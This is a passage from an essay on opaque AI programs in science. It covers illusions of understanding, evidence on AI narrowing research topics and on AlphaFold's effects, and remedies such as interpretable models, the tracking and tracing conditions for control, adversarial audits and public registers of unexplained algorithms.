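Psychologists have good evidence that people overestimate their own understanding even without AI. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to people. Those who were told that scientists had explained a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it slightly higher, although the text contained no explanation.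 People who use an opaque program could gain similar confidence even though, unlike in that experiment, nobody is supposed to understand how it works.

AI may also be narrowing the range of topics that scientists study. In a study published in 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent smaller. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the difference in output does not show how much the tools helped them. The narrower range could reflect a rush to subjects with plenty of data, and neither figure measures scientists' understanding.

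Other evidence counts against the warning. Mathematicians knew that they did not understand the Riemann proof, and Buzzard said so at once. According to a 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new laboratory structures, which tended to be less similar to known ones. Better laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold 2 sooner, but the figures do not suggest that biologists had stopped determining structures experimentally.

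Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, describes a kind of understanding that this debate tends to leave out, which consists of skills people have worked to acquire, such as a radiologist's ability to spot a tumour. People can use an opaque program to become more skilled even if it provides no explanation. This suggests that real gains can be told from illusory ones by taking the program away and seeing what people can do. Go players kept improving on moves they could not have memorised, but the Polish doctors found fewer growths without their software than they had before they started using it.

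### Remedies

People could avoid opaque programs where they have a choice. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls it "a myth" that accuracy and interpretability always conflict. Caruana's readable pneumonia model, which was nearly as accurate as the neural network, supports her claim. But the claim concerns data that already come in meaningful categories, such as age or blood pressure. Nobody has a readable program that plays Go or predicts protein structures as well as the opaque ones.

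In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) breaks the vague demand for human control into two conditions. Scientists must be able to establish that a method meets the standards of their field (tracking), and at least one of them must be able to follow how it reached its result (tracing). A standard laboratory technique for copying DNA meets both, since a biologist can check each step against current benchmarks and explain how the result came about. Methods can meet each condition to different degrees. AlphaFold does fairly well on tracking, thanks to CASP, and badly on tracing. An auditor could use the two conditions to say what a given program lacks, which is more useful than calling it a black box.

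The audits Peters wants will do little good if they only repeat ordinary tests. People found the worst faults in KataGo, the image classifiers and the binding programs by trying to make the programs fail. Auditors should do the same, and publish the conditions under which the programs failed.

Zittrain addresses a different problem, that nobody knows where unexplained answers are in use, by proposing a public record of them. A useful entry would list the program, the decisions that depend on it, the range over which it has been tested, and what its users would do if it failed. Such a record might have shown the US National Weather Service which products depended on its old regional model before it retired the model.

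A more modest register in Britain has had discouraging results. The government requires its departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in certain kinds of decision, but a parliamentary committee noted in 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January. Companies have stronger reasons than government departments for secrecy, because depositing their data and programs, as Zittrain wants, would give them to competitors. A register would be easier to enforce if it covered only high-stakes uses and let only approved researchers see the confidential parts.

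It would also miss cases where people wrongly think they have an explanation. The Victorian navy would probably not have registered lime juice as an unexplained remedy, because its sourness seemed to explain why it worked. To catch such mistakes, someone has to test the explanation as well as the solution, by using it to predict the effect of a change and then making the change. Holst and Frolich tested the theory that scurvy was acid poisoning this way.
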